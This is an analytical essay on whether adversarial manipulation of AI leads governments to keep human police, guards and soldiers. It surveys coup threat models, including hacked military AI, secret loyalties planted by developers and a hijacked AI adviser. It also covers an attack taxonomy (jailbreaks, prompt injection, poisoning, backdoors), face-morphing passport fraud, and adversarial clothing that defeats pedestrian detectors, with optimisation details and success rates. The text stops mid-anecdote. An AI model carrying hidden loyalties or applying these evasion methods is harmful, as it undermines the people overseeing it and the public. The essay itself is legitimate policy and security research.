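# Adversarial manipulation of AI as a reason states keep human enforcers

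## Why rulers need enforcers, and why attacks on AI might preserve them

Adversarial manipulation of artificial intelligence (AI) is deliberate action by an opponent that makes an AI system err, disobey its operator or serve someone else. Engineers study it as a security problem, but it also bears on whether a government could do without its enforcers, meaning the police officers, border guards, intelligence officers and soldiers on domestic duty who carry out its coercive work. Several writers expect AI to take over much of that work and so free rulers from depending on people who can refuse orders. One reply is that rulers will keep human enforcers because an opponent can fool or hijack a machine. The question arises in democracies as well as autocracies, since elected governments also buy such systems and depend on officers who may refuse orders.

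### The ruler's dependence on other people

The American theorist of nonviolent resistance Gene Sharp argued in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (1990) that rulers depend on other people for legitimacy, helpers and their skills, habits of obedience, material resources and the means to punish, and that those people can stop supplying them. The groups whose cooperation a ruler needs to stay in power are usually called pillars of support. *Pillars of Support* (2019), a guide for activists from the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict, takes its definition of the term from Sharp and adds that a ruler loses control once these groups stop cooperating.

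Police and soldiers differ from a ruler's other sources of support because the ruler uses them to maintain the others. Sharp observed that loyal police and soldiers can punish a part of the population that stops obeying, but something other than punishment has to keep the police and soldiers themselves obedient. They may become lax or mutiny. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could erode human influence over institutions, describes two resulting restraints on governments. A government cannot do too much harm to its security forces, or to the part of the population they come from, because those forces could overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Organisations and individuals within the forces can also refuse particular orders.

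Economists and political scientists treat the same dependence as a principal-agent problem. A principal, here the ruler, gives a task to an agent who has different interests and whom he cannot fully observe or control. The problem is acute when the agents are armed, because forces strong enough to defeat a mass uprising are also strong enough to remove the ruler. Scholars call this the guardianship dilemma. Paine points out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that these forces can also be disloyal by failing to stop the uprising.

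Most disloyalty falls short of a coup. *Preventive Repression* (2018) formally models the agencies whose job is to stop opponents from organising. In the model, an agent can cheat through "politics", using his influence to take a larger share at the ruler's expense, or through "corruption", enriching himself without reducing the ruler's takings. The ruler is more likely to survive when politics is the only way to cheat, even though it reduces the ruler's share, because opportunities for corruption distort the agency's incentive to look for threats.

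Agents can also hide what they do. *Functionaries of Repression* (2025) models officials who disagree with the regime and let a protest go ahead when they can claim that nobody could have controlled it. The paper's statistical analysis of Russian cases from 2017 and 2018 supports the model. Officials know that, from the capital, a protest they could not stop looks much like one they chose not to stop. This gives enforcers leverage even where open refusal would be suicidal.

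### The claim that AI could replace them

An automated force seems to remove the agent from the principal-agent problem. Roff made an early version of this argument on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva. She started from a theory that leaders survive by rewarding the coalition that keeps them in office. Those who commit violence for a ruler have a claim on such rewards, and people are "easily corruptible, insincere, jealous, and fickle". An autonomous weapon needs no reward, so a ruler who owned enough of them could intimidate his former partners instead of rewarding them. The political scientist Steven Feldstein (2019) applied the point to surveillance in *How Artificial Intelligence Is Reshaping Repression*. He lists help with "principal-agent loyalty problems" as AI's first advantage to autocrats, before its low cost.

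The fullest statement of this argument is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI. The report argues that even dictators rely on other people today, which spreads power through society, and that sufficiently advanced AI would let a leader replace those people with systems "singularly loyal" to him. Soldiers matter most, because a coup now requires persuading many of them to take part, or at least to stay out of the way. Forethought expects pressure to make military and government AI follow the law, and does not assume slavish obedience by default, but it describes how that pressure could fail. For example, while a rival power is arming, a head of state might insist that the systems obey him as commander-in-chief, without anyone settling what they should do when his orders conflict with the law. The report also warns that a developer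 could plant secret loyalties in a system without its owner's knowledge.

In *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, a Lawfare article, the law professor Matthew Tokson (2025) makes a similar case about policing in the United States. A commander with automated police has fewer officers to win over, and at the extreme, one person controlling the system could dominate an area without human allies. Tokson contrasts automated systems with the South Korean soldiers who did not fire on unarmed people defending the parliament in 2024. Such systems would not hesitate in that way or leak documents to a newspaper afterwards.

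These claims concern different periods. Forethought writes about AI that surpasses top human experts and robots that can fully replace soldiers, and says both are well beyond the systems of 2025. The machines Tokson describes as already in use do much less. Chinese police robots scan public places for wanted people and follow any they find until the police arrive. Some can knock a suspect over or fire a net. Weber writes in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* that Chinese officers increasingly sit at screens in command centres while AI does tasks that police once did. The political scientist Jie Lian argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (2026) that surveillance still depends on people to act on what the cameras show, and that those people can still shirk, defect or disobey.

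However, even partial replacement of human enforcers can matter. A commenter on Roff's post suggested that riot-control robots supervised remotely by humans would reduce the number of people whose loyalty a ruler has to secure. Digital records would show what each operator did, and a few armed loyalists could watch over a building full of unarmed operators. People would remain in the chain of command but have much less power to break it. So evidence that a state has kept human enforcers does not show whether they can still restrain it. That also depends on how many there are and whether they can refuse orders without being detected instantly.

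### The argument from manipulation

The argument that attacks on AI will preserve human enforcers has four premises:

1. Opponents can manipulate AI enforcers.
2. Rulers, or their security chiefs, know this.
3. The resulting risk is worse for them than the risk from human agents.
4. They therefore keep people in the posts that are exposed to attack.

Each calls for a different kind of evidence, and it is easy to prove the first and suppose that one has proved the last.

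Whether opponents can manipulate the systems is a technical question. Laboratory attacks are useful evidence, but attacks on deployed systems are better, when carried out by people with the access and skill that a dissident, a smuggler or a foreign intelligence service really has. The evidence also has to be recent, since a weakness in a model from five years ago may be gone. Forethought concedes that it is fundamentally difficult today to make AI systems "adversarially robust", meaning reliable under deliberate attack, and expects that hackers could seize military AI.

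Evidence of what rulers know appears in procurement rules, internal guidance, testing budgets, and the public warnings of security services. These documents have to show concern about someone causing AI to make mistakes, not just a general worry that it makes them. The principal-agent problem also makes this evidence harder to interpret, because rulers learn about a system's weaknesses from people with their own interests. The vendor has a reason to play the weaknesses down, and a police chief whose department would shrink has a reason to play them up. The chief's warning is some evidence that he believes the system is weak, but stronger evidence that he wants to protect his department.

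The argument depends most on the comparison of risks, which is also the hardest part to test. A list of successful attacks on AI does not settle the comparison, because human guards take bribes and soldiers stand aside. Testing it would require knowing, for the same task, how often each kind of enforcer fails, how much the failure harms the ruler, and whether failures happen singly or together. The risk of failing together favours the argument from manipulation. Forethought notes that if one developer's AI designs most of a country's military systems, the systems may share vulnerabilities, so a few flaws would be enough to compromise most of them. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when many units fail at once from one shared cause. Human forces can also collapse together, but an attacker cannot usually cause that with a piece of code.

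The evidence for the last premise is which posts states automate, which they leave to people, and what reasons they give. The presence of people is weak evidence by itself, because the law may require them, the machine may be unable to make an arrest, or the robot may cost more than the guard. The strongest evidence would be a state that had a working system, learned of an attack on it, and brought officers back.

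Even a ruler who accepts the first three premises could reject the fourth. He might buy from several suppliers, cut the system off from outside networks, or accept the danger because he fears a rival more. Forethought grants that militaries will be cautious, but predicts that competition and crises will push them to deploy AI anyway. In its account, the hackability of military AI therefore leads to a new kind of coup and does little to keep soldiers employed. Keeping human soldiers may not remove the risk from hacking either. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the army is still largely human but relies on a single AI adviser. Officers who want a coup hack the adviser, which then tells everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded.

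### Kinds of attack

Attacks on AI differ in what the attacker must be able to touch and in what he gains.

| Attack | What the attacker must be able to touch | What he gains |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | The scene: his face, clothing, vehicle or anything else a sensor records | The system fails to detect or recognise its target |
| Impersonation | The scene, or the photograph with which the system compares a face | The system accepts one person as another |
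| Jailbreak | The prompt: he types to a language model himself | The model does what its rules forbid |
| Prompt injection | Material that the model will read, such as a web page, an email or a seized file | The model follows his instructions as if its operator had given them |
| Data poisoning | The data from which the model learns | The model learns something false, in general or about chosen targets |
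| Backdoor | The training data, the model or its code, and later the trigger or access route | Hidden behaviour that he can switch on |
| System compromise | The network: cameras, databases, accounts | He can watch, alter or shut down the system without fooling the model |

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives standard definitions for most of these terms and sorts attacks by the attacker's aim, access and knowledge. Evasion uses adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately changed so that a trained model misclassifies them. In a well-known case, a vision system reads an altered stop sign as a speed limit sign. Poisoning happens during training. A backdoor that works by poisoning requires the attacker to plant a pattern in the training data and later show the same pattern to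 the finished model, which is hard for a street protester but easier for a supplier.

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system. In a "white-box" attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its training data and design. In a "black-box" attack, the attacker knows little or nothing and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. White-box results show the worst case, but black-box results are better evidence of what an outsider could soon do to a police system.

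The technical literature treats system compromise as a separate problem. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the surrounding platform to ordinary cybersecurity because these attacks do not exploit the statistical way a model learns. The distinction matters less to a ruler. An intruder who controls the camera network does not need an adversarial example, and the intrusion would have been possible even if the network used no AI. It is still a risk of automation if automation is the reason for having so many connected cameras.

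The taxonomy gives little reason to expect that anyone can close these holes. Vassilev and colleagues report that the machine-learning algorithms in wide use have no formal security proofs comparable to those for parts of modern cryptography, which hold under stated conditions. They also report that defences are mostly empirical, meaning that developers adopt them because they seem to work, and a new attack may defeat them. This supports the first premise in principle, but it does not show that attacks take few resources or happen often. Rulers also have no such proof of security for human enforcers.

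### Manipulation and plain error

AI systems also fail when no one is attacking them. Vassilev and colleagues exclude such failures, including ordinary inaccuracy, from their subject. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, by the political scientists Anastasopoulos and Lian, describes the trouble these failures alone can cause a regime. False positives, where the system flags people who are no threat, overwhelm the security services with false leads and show citizens that obedience will not keep them safe. False negatives, where it misses people who are a threat, make the regime feel safer than it is. Adjusting the system to reduce one kind of error tends to increase the other.

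Censorship can also weaken the models used to enforce it. In an interview with Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Molly Roberts, who studies Chinese censorship, described an argument by the political scientist Eddie Yang that when people censor themselves, a model meant to recognise forbidden speech has few examples to learn from, so it fails in a crisis, when such speech suddenly surges. The effect resembles data poisoning, but people who stay silent out of fear are not manipulating the model. Those who reword posts to get past the filter are practising evasion, which Roberts called a game of cat and mouse.

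*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that "machine loyalty" is not loyalty, because a ruler cannot punish a system that feels nothing, and that autonomous systems will develop in ways their owners can neither predict nor correct. If that is right, rulers have reason to distrust these systems and keep human enforcers even when no one is trying to attack the AI.

An error rate is an average over ordinary cases, so it can understate how often a system will fail against an opponent. An opponent looks for the unusual case in which the system fails and then exploits it repeatedly, so a camera that misses one passer-by in a hundred may miss a trained smuggler every time. Better data and tuning reduce ordinary error but may do nothing against someone who adapts to them. A ruler may also be unable to tell an attack from ordinary error. An attacker can hide behind a system known to be unreliable,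 much as the Russian officials could hide their defiance behind protests that looked ungovernable.

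## Fooling face recognition at borders and checkpoints

Passport control is a good case for judging whether AI is easier to deceive than the people it might replace, because scientists have tested both on nearly the same task. An officer decides whether the traveller is the person in the passport photograph, and an automated gate makes the same decision with a camera and software. People still supervise the gates and can override them, according to *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification*, so the gates have replaced only part of the officer's work to date.

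### How a face check works

A face check has five steps:

1. A camera photographs the traveller, and the system retrieves a second photograph from the passport or a database.
2. A neural network turns each photograph into a template, which is a list of numbers describing the face. Training makes these lists similar for photographs of one person and different for photographs of different people.
3. The software compares the two templates and computes a similarity score, for example from the sum of the differences between corresponding numbers.
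4. It checks the score against a threshold that the operator has chosen.
5. If the score reaches the threshold, the system treats the two photographs as showing the same person. If not, it rejects the match.

The score varies even between two honest photographs of one person. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, a guide for passport and border agencies from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), list ageing, injury, surgery and poor image quality among the causes. The threshold is therefore a compromise between two kinds of error. If *s* is the score and *t* the threshold:

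- the false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people in which *s* ≥ *t*
- the false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two photographs of one person in which *s* < *t*

A higher threshold lets fewer impostors through but turns away more genuine travellers. NIST's *FATE MORPH*, the results page for ongoing tests, compares face recognition algorithms at a false match rate of 0.0001, or one wrong acceptance in 10,000 comparisons.

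A passport gate performs one-to-one verification, comparing the traveller with the person he claims to be. A watchlist requires a one-to-many search, comparing him with everyone on the list, so the chance of a false match rises with the length of the list. If the list has *N* entries, the false match rate is *f* and the comparisons are independent, an innocent traveller has a probability of 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N* of matching at least one entry. With *f* = 0.0001 and *N* = 10,000, that is about 63%. The operator has to either set a stricter threshold, which makes the system more likely to miss wanted people, or employ staff to review the candidates.

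Impersonation at a gate requires a false match, while evasion of a watchlist camera requires a false non-match.

### Where attacks enter the chain

In the simplest attack, someone holds up a printed photograph or a screen to the camera, or wears a mask, and the system correctly processes a false face. Engineers call this a presentation attack. The defence is presentation attack detection, also called liveness detection, which checks for signs that the camera is not recording a real face. Passive detection uses ordinary images, while active detection requires the user to do something, such as turn their head.

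Morphing corrupts the passport photograph, possibly years before the traveller reaches a gate. A morph is a blend of two or more faces that resembles each of them. *Face morphing attacks* describes the usual fraud, in which a person with no criminal record applies for a passport using a blend of his own face and that of someone whose record bars him from travelling. Both can then use the passport. Checks for forgery find nothing wrong because the passport is genuine and was issued by the real authority. *Detecting morphed passport photos* (Robertson, Mungall and colleagues, 2018) explains that fraudsters turned to passports of this kind because modern passports are so hard to alter.

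In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds false video to the software behind it. This mainly threatens remote checks, where applicants prove their identity on their own phones and so control the device. *EAB 2026*, a topic page on the trade news site Biometric Update, includes a description of injection as the key emerging weakness of such checks. Liveness detection may not help, because there is no mask or screen in front of a camera to detect. At a government's own gate, the attacker would first have to compromise the system by breaking into the equipment.

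Adversarial patterns interfere with the step that turns a photograph into a template. The camera records the wearer's face accurately, but a pattern worn on the face, designed to exploit the neural network, shifts the template towards someone else's or away from the wearer's own. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated this in 2016 with printed spectacle frames. Of the four methods, this is the most specific to AI, since the pattern would not make a human observer mistake the wearer for another person. It is poorly suited to borders because the attacker needs to know a good deal about the network, a software update may make the pattern ineffective, and an attendant can tell him to take the glasses off.

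### Masks, screens and remote checks

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) is NIST's evaluation of passive detection software. It covered 82 algorithms, and the best missed almost no printed photographs or screen replays, according to Biometric Update's *ID R&D claims leadership among ‘extremely accurate’ leaders in NIST PAD test*. Realistic silicone masks were harder, and only three algorithms could detect them while rejecting fewer than 5% of genuine users. A 5% rejection rate is the most a working system can tolerate, according to Biometric Update's *Alice gets high scores for PAD face biometric ID verification*. No algorithm caught every type of attack, as Ngan explained in Biometric Update's *NIST unmasks results of presentation attack detection and image defect software testing*.

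The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has since tested the identity checks that people complete with a phone, in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally. The rally's three parts covered matching a selfie to an identity document, deciding whether the document is genuine, and detecting presentation attacks. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that the department tested matching products from 16 vendors on consumer smartphones with 1,632 volunteers. Ten met all the department's minimum thresholds, and five met its stricter goals.

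The document checks did much worse. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that the system that rejected the fewest genuine documents, 0.6%, accepted 13.8% of fraudulent ones. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of fraudulent ones.

Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that detection of presentation attacks worked better than document checking but far worse than face matching, with wide differences between products. The department tested six active and twelve passive systems. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports that an active system from Identy.io missed none of the attacks, the best result of all eighteen. The vendor Paravision (2026)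 claims that its own product was the only passive one to meet every threshold and that it beat the best active system on security. The two companies' claims are hard to reconcile if they use the same measure, and both companies have a commercial interest in the results.

A government that buys carefully can probably stop most people who try to fool a camera with a photograph or a screen. But a perfect test record covers only the attacks the testers tried. Staff at a checkpoint may also notice a traveller wearing a mask, a protection that a phone at home lacks and that the tests don't measure.

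Human passport checks offer limited protection against masks. In *Hyper-realistic Face Masks in a Live Passport-Checking Task*, museum visitors rather than border officers compared a man in a realistic mask with a passport. They accepted him in 82% of cases when the passport photograph showed him in the mask, but in 8% when it showed someone else without a mask. The mask therefore helped him little unless the passport also showed it.

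### Morphed passports

Morphing deserves more attention than masks because it defeats the most accurate part of the system. NIST measures this weakness as the share of morphs that match both people whose faces they combine. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* describes results for five leading developers that Mei Ngan of NIST presented at a workshop in May 2026. Over seven years, the developers had greatly reduced their error rates on ordinary photographs, but their vulnerability to morphs had fallen little, if at all. This is probably because a matcher has to accept a traveller whose photograph was taken years ago, and a good morph may look no less like the traveller than an old photograph does.

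Agencies can add software to detect morphs. Single-image detectors look for traces of blending in the suspect photograph alone. Differential detectors compare it with a trusted photograph of the traveller, such as one just taken at the gate, and look for signs that the passport photograph also contains someone else. When it released its guide in August 2025, NIST reported that the best single-image detectors caught up to 100% of morphs while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine photographs, if trained on examples from the same morphing software. The detection rate could fall well below 40% on morphs from unfamiliar software. The best differential detectors caught between 72% and 90% across different kinds of software. In May 2026, Ngan gave the example of a leading differential detector that catches about 72% of morphs and wrongly flags 1% of genuine photographs.

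An attacker's choice of morphing method therefore matters a great deal. Kiran Raja of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology told the same workshop that morphs from diffusion models, a recent kind of image generator, are the hardest to detect, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*. But older methods still work against some detectors. *Validation-Guided Prompt Selection for Differential Morphing Attack Detection* (2026) tested AI models that judge a pair of photographs from a written prompt. The best prompt caught all 80 morphs made by two of the methods tested but missed 23 of 40 made by landmark-based blending, the oldest approach. The samples are small, but NIST found similar differences between morphing methods.

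A detector that catches 72% of morphs may also be of limited use at a busy gate. Suppose 100,000 travellers pass through and ten have morphed passports. The detector flags about seven of the ten and about 1,000 honest travellers, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. Ngan suggests running detectors in the background for now and investigating flagged cases afterwards. That might expose a fraud, but the traveller would already be in the country.

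Ngan and Grother also note that a morph detector adds false rejections, which gate operators want to keep low. Operators can compensate by making the face matcher less strict, but that may let more ordinary impostors through.

People have used morphed photos to obtain real passports. Ngan and Grother cite a 2018 report in *Der Spiegel* that German activists from the Peng collective had got a photomontage into a passport. They also cite a 2022 conference presentation on morphing cases in Slovenia. They write that traditional border and immigration work exposed the known cases. This favours human enforcers, though it may only mean that few agencies were using detection software.

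Nobody knows how common face-morphing fraud is. Biometric Update's *EAB examines biometric enrollment integrity protections against face morphing* reports that Christoph Busch, a biometrics researcher, called the question impossible to answer at a workshop. It also describes a survey at a NIST conference in which 10 of 112 respondents said they had seen more than 200 morphing incidents in 2024, and another six said they had seen at least 50. Conference attendees are not a random sample, and several may have counted the same incidents, but their answers make it unlikely that morphing happens only in laboratories.

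The most effective defence is to stop applicants from supplying their own photographs. Germany has placed photo kiosks from its state-owned printer at about 5,500 locations, and the rules require that staff can see them at all times. The security of the gate then depends partly on town hall clerks. It also depends on foreign governments, because the gate has to read their passports too, and many of those governments still accept photographs from applicants.

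Border services have known about this weakness for years. Frontex, the European Union's border agency, devoted sessions of a biometrics conference to morphing and national measures against it. The EU has spent around €20 million on research into detecting morphs. Both responses aim to repair the automated check rather than replace gates with officers.

### How often officers accept the wrong face

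Replacing gates with officers would make sense only if officers were harder to fool. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, tested 30 officers at the Sydney passport office on a normal working day. Students posing as applicants went from desk to desk, and at each one the officer had ten seconds to decide whether a photograph on a laptop showed the student standing there. About half the photographs showed someone else. The officers rejected 6% of the valid photographs and accepted 14% of the false ones.

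Conditions were easier than at a real border in some ways. The valid photographs were only days old, and the researchers had to pick each false one from a varied group of 17 students of the same sex, while a real impostor can look for a closer match. Officers with long service were no more accurate than recent recruits. On a standard face-matching test, the officers scored 79.2%, against 81.3% for the general population, which is not a significant difference. But across the tests, some officers made no mistakes, while others scored below 70%, where guessing would give 50%.

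The officers' 14% is not directly comparable with the 0.01% false match rate at which NIST compares algorithms. White and colleagues chose lookalikes, which a general false match rate does not require. The officers also met far more impostors than they would at work, which may have made them more alert or more suspicious. A fairer comparison gives people and machines the same photographs. *Unlocking the power of partnership* (Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues, 2025) reports that machines often perform at or near the top of the human range in such tests, even at telling identical twins apart. A good machine is safer than an average officer against a traveller who simply borrows a lookalike's passport.

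Both do worse with morphs. In *Fraudulent ID using face morphs*, volunteers played passport officers and decided whether a traveller matched his passport photograph. They wrongly accepted only 8% of photographs of a different person. *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection* (Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues, 2022) reports, in its review of earlier work, that they accepted 68% when the photograph was an equal blend of the traveller and someone else. Nobody had told the volunteers about morphs. David Robertson, who has run several of these experiments, told the 2026 workshop that a briefing improved the result by only 10%.

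Godage and colleagues then tested people who check identities for a living. They made 400 morphs from photographs of 48 people, removed the visible flaws by hand, and paired the morphs with pictures from a real border gate. The paired test included 469 specialists, mostly government employees, and 103 people without such experience. According to a summary of the study in EINSTEIN Consortium's *Man vs Machine* (2026), from an EU-funded research project, border guards were 64.7% accurate and face comparison experts 72.6%, where guessing would give 50%. People did worse when they had only the suspect photograph, with no gate picture to compare it to. Four detection algorithms that Godage and colleagues ran on their images were more accurate than the human observers.

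These percentages are not directly comparable with Ngan's 72%, because accuracy counts both morphs caught and genuine photographs correctly passed. If half the photographs were morphs, a detector that caught 72% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the genuine ones would be 85.5% accurate. Border guards were about 20 points less accurate than that, though the comparison is rough because the two tests used different images.

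Some people do much better than this. Godage and colleagues cite an experiment in which 14 experienced observers, including border control specialists, judged single photographs with 97% accuracy. In a companion test with two photographs, five experienced observers scored 86%. Bobak, Dowsett and Bate (2016), in *Solving the Border Control Problem*, found that seven "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional memory for faces, outperformed ordinary participants on matching tasks like those at a border, though the tasks did not involve morphs. Robertson nevertheless recommends choosing border staff for this talent, since training achieves so little. A ruler who took that advice would keep a few gifted officers but could still automate the other posts.

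### Officers and machines together

Phillips and colleagues studied whether a person and a machine recognise faces better together than either does alone. They used 73 people's ratings of whether 84 difficult pairs of photographs showed the same person, and averaged each person's ratings with the scores of a face recognition network. The participants ranged from students to professional forensic examiners. Performance was measured by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random pair showing the same person gets a higher rating than a random pair showing two different people. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

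The machine scored 0.947 alone. Averaging its scores with each person's ratings raised the mean to 0.962, but about a quarter of these pairings did worse than the machine by itself. Whether a person helped depended mainly on the gap in ability, and someone who scored up to 0.092 below the machine usually still improved the result. Using only partners within that margin, and the machine alone otherwise, raised the mean to 0.969. Well-chosen pairs of people with no machine did about as well. The network dates from 2015, so people would probably need to be more accurate to improve on a current one.

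In this experiment, the person and the machine judged independently. At a gate, the supervisor usually knows the machine's decision, which can bias his own judgement. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* found that people were less accurate when a label gave a wrong verdict than when it gave none, particularly when it called an impostor a match. Even without a verdict, they recognised only 40% to 69% of mismatched pairs. Supervisors are therefore least reliable when an attack has succeeded and the gate has shown a match.

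People can also be the weak point in a one-to-many search. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, passport officers examined lists of possible matches that commercial software had selected. The officers checked about 60 such lists a day in their normal work, yet they made errors on roughly half the test lists and did no better than untrained students.

A morph fools both the machine and the guard backing it up because it looks like the traveller. The two are therefore likely to miss the same morphs, so the guard catches fewer of those the machine missed than the guard's own success rate suggests. But guards differ so much in ability that a traveller who gets past one may fail with the next, whereas a morph that passes one gate should pass every gate with the same software. Researchers now measure how widely a morph works, and an international standard from 2025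 counts how many recognition systems it fools and with how many photographs of the traveller.

The EINSTEIN Consortium recommends relying on the algorithm when it gives a confident result and sending only uncertain cases to a person. According to its summary, such combinations can detect morphs better than either alone. The officer who receives the uncertain cases has to investigate them. Ngan and Grother suggest taking a new photograph, comparing scars, moles and ears, and checking fingerprints if the passport holds them. An honest officer may well uncover a fraud that a guard in a booth would have missed, but a border needs far fewer investigators than guards.

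## Evading cameras and automated surveillance in public places

Identifying people is harder with a street camera than at a passport gate. People don't stop in front of the camera or hand over a document, and they may be far away, half hidden or facing the other way. The software has to find each person in the picture before it can identify them, which gives an opponent more steps to interfere with.

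### From a crowd to an alert

In the first step, detection, a neural network draws boxes on the image and gives each one a label, such as "person", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual threshold at around 0.5. If every box around a person scores less than that, the system treats the spot as empty. The network tends to draw several boxes around the same person, so the software keeps the one with the highest score and deletes any that overlap it heavily.

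A tracker then links the boxes across frames, so that the system follows one person down a street instead of counting a new one each time. If the face is clear enough, recognition software compares it with a watchlist, using the same kind of templates and thresholds as a border gate. Other software may flag people for what they do, and may use much more than video. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, by Barez, Friend and colleagues, describes a police platform in Xinjiang, in western China, that combines camera footage with Wi-Fi data and checkpoint records to flag "risky" people.

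Protesters have mostly attacked the recognition step. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* mentions the umbrellas, masks and laser pointers that people in Hong Kong used against cameras, and the "dazzle" make-up of Russian activists. A mask covers the features the software uses to compute a template, an umbrella blocks the view, and a laser can blind the sensor. People can use masks and umbrellas without knowing how the software works, and both also work against an officer watching the screen. But a masked man alone on an empty street attracts attention, so these methods work best when many people use them together.

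People can use other methods against the later steps. *PapMOT* (2025) tested printed patches against trackers, and a tracker gave the wearer a new identity within 30 frames, or about a second of ordinary video. The camera still films him, but the system can no longer connect him to his earlier movements. To avoid software that flags behaviour, people use coded language, move from public posts to private chats, or leave their phones at home. This deprives the system of data, but an organiser without a phone also finds it harder to reach his supporters.

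### Clothes that hide the wearer from a detector

Most of the recent research concerns the detection step. If the detector never draws a box around someone, a tracker that depends on those boxes cannot follow that person. To design a pattern that prevents detection, an attacker digitally pastes it onto people in many photographs, runs a detector on the results, and repeatedly adjusts the colours to lower the scores. The attacker is looking for the pattern *p* that minimises E[max *c*(*x*, *p*)], where *c* is the confidence of a box labelled "person" in image *x*, the maximum is over all such boxes, and E is the average over many images. The attacker also randomly varies the pattern's position, rotation and brightness during this process, so that the printed version does not depend on one exact view.

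Early patterns were square patches worn on the chest. Newer ones cover a whole shirt and trousers, which gives the attacker a larger area to use and keeps part of the pattern in view as the wearer turns. The best physical test of such clothes is *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Two actors wore a printed set while turning in circles in front of a camera, usually four metres away, and the detector failed to find them in 96% of frames. The researchers then added nine published defences to the detector, one at a time, and the clothes still evaded detection in at least 65% of frames. Two of the defences, each built around a model trained to spot adversarial patches, made no difference.

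The results depended heavily on what the designers knew. One defence is adversarial training, in which developers train the detector on manipulated images to make it resist them. Clothes designed against the undefended detector fooled the adversarially trained one in only 5% of frames. The set that reached 65% did so because Zhang and colleagues had used the trained detector in designing it. But seven of the nine defences were not used in the design, and the clothes still beat each of them in about 70% of frames or more. An outsider may therefore not need to know exactly which defence the police have bought, although these tests used versions of the same type of detector.

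Wang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *AdvTiles*, tested whether a camouflage pattern optimised against one detector also works against others. In simulation, the pattern hid people from an older version of the same product 76% of the time and from a version released in 2026 63% of the time. Several of the researchers work at the Chinese Academy of Military Science, so at least one branch of the Chinese state knows about this weakness, although the country's police chiefs may not.

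### Distance, angle and light

Patterns that work on a computer often do worse outdoors. Printers do not reproduce colours exactly, and cameras add noise. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) reports that when three cameras photographed an unchanging laboratory scene every 30 seconds, successive pictures still differed considerably. Cloth also folds, and *UNDREAM* (2025) points out that the usual design process ignores how a pattern interacts with light and with the material it is applied to.

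The farther away a person is, the fewer pixels show the pattern. In simulated tests by Wang and colleagues, adversarial clothes hid people from detectors 96% of the time at three metres and 61% at nine. Some of the success at nine metres was not due to the design, because detectors miss more people at longer range whatever they wear. Random camouflage with no adversarial design hid people 17% of the time at three metres and 32% at nine, so the advantage of the adversarial clothes shrank from 79 percentage points to 29. In a physical test, the printed clothes succeeded more than 90% of the time at most viewing angles, but a street camera may well be more than nine metres from the people it films.

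The physical tests of small patches cover even shorter distances. Yan and colleagues tested a printed square 24 centimetres wide at up to 1.5 metres, which they call far range, with the wearer turned no more than 30 degrees from the camera. Whole outfits work better when the wearer turns, but the clothes made by Zhang and colleagues were least effective from the side, where less of the pattern shows. Cameras mounted high on poles also film people from a steep downward angle. Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSerial*, designed clothing for that view and report a success rate of about 75% in a physical test. They also acknowledge that earlier patches have had much less effect on deployed surveillance systems than researchers expected.

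A pattern that defeats the detector in most frames may not be enough if one detection raises an alert. With a 65% success rate per frame, and if frames were independent, the wearer would get through ten frames undetected only about 1% of the time. At 96% per frame, he would manage it about two times in three. His real chances are better than this because neighbouring frames show him at almost the same angle and so are not independent. But he has to pass many cameras, and the operator may need only one good picture. This is why Huang and colleagues trained their pattern to cause long unbroken runs of failure. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, also recommends judging attacks by how long they last and whether they work on several kinds of sensor.

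The published success rates are also hard to compare. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) reports that many researchers test their patches only on a computer or run unsystematic physical tests. Zhang, Wang and Yan all attacked published detectors, not a police force's own system. Their work shows that an attacker who knows the detector can hide from it at a few metres. It does not show that a protester could cross a city that way, and an officer on the street would still see him.

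### The Marines and the cardboard box

Evasion does not require computing. Task and Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells a story from the defence analyst Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* about a test by DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA wanted a system that could warn a squad of approaching people. Marines walked around in front of it for six days to provide training data. On the seventh day, they tried to reach and touch the robot carrying the sensor without being detected.

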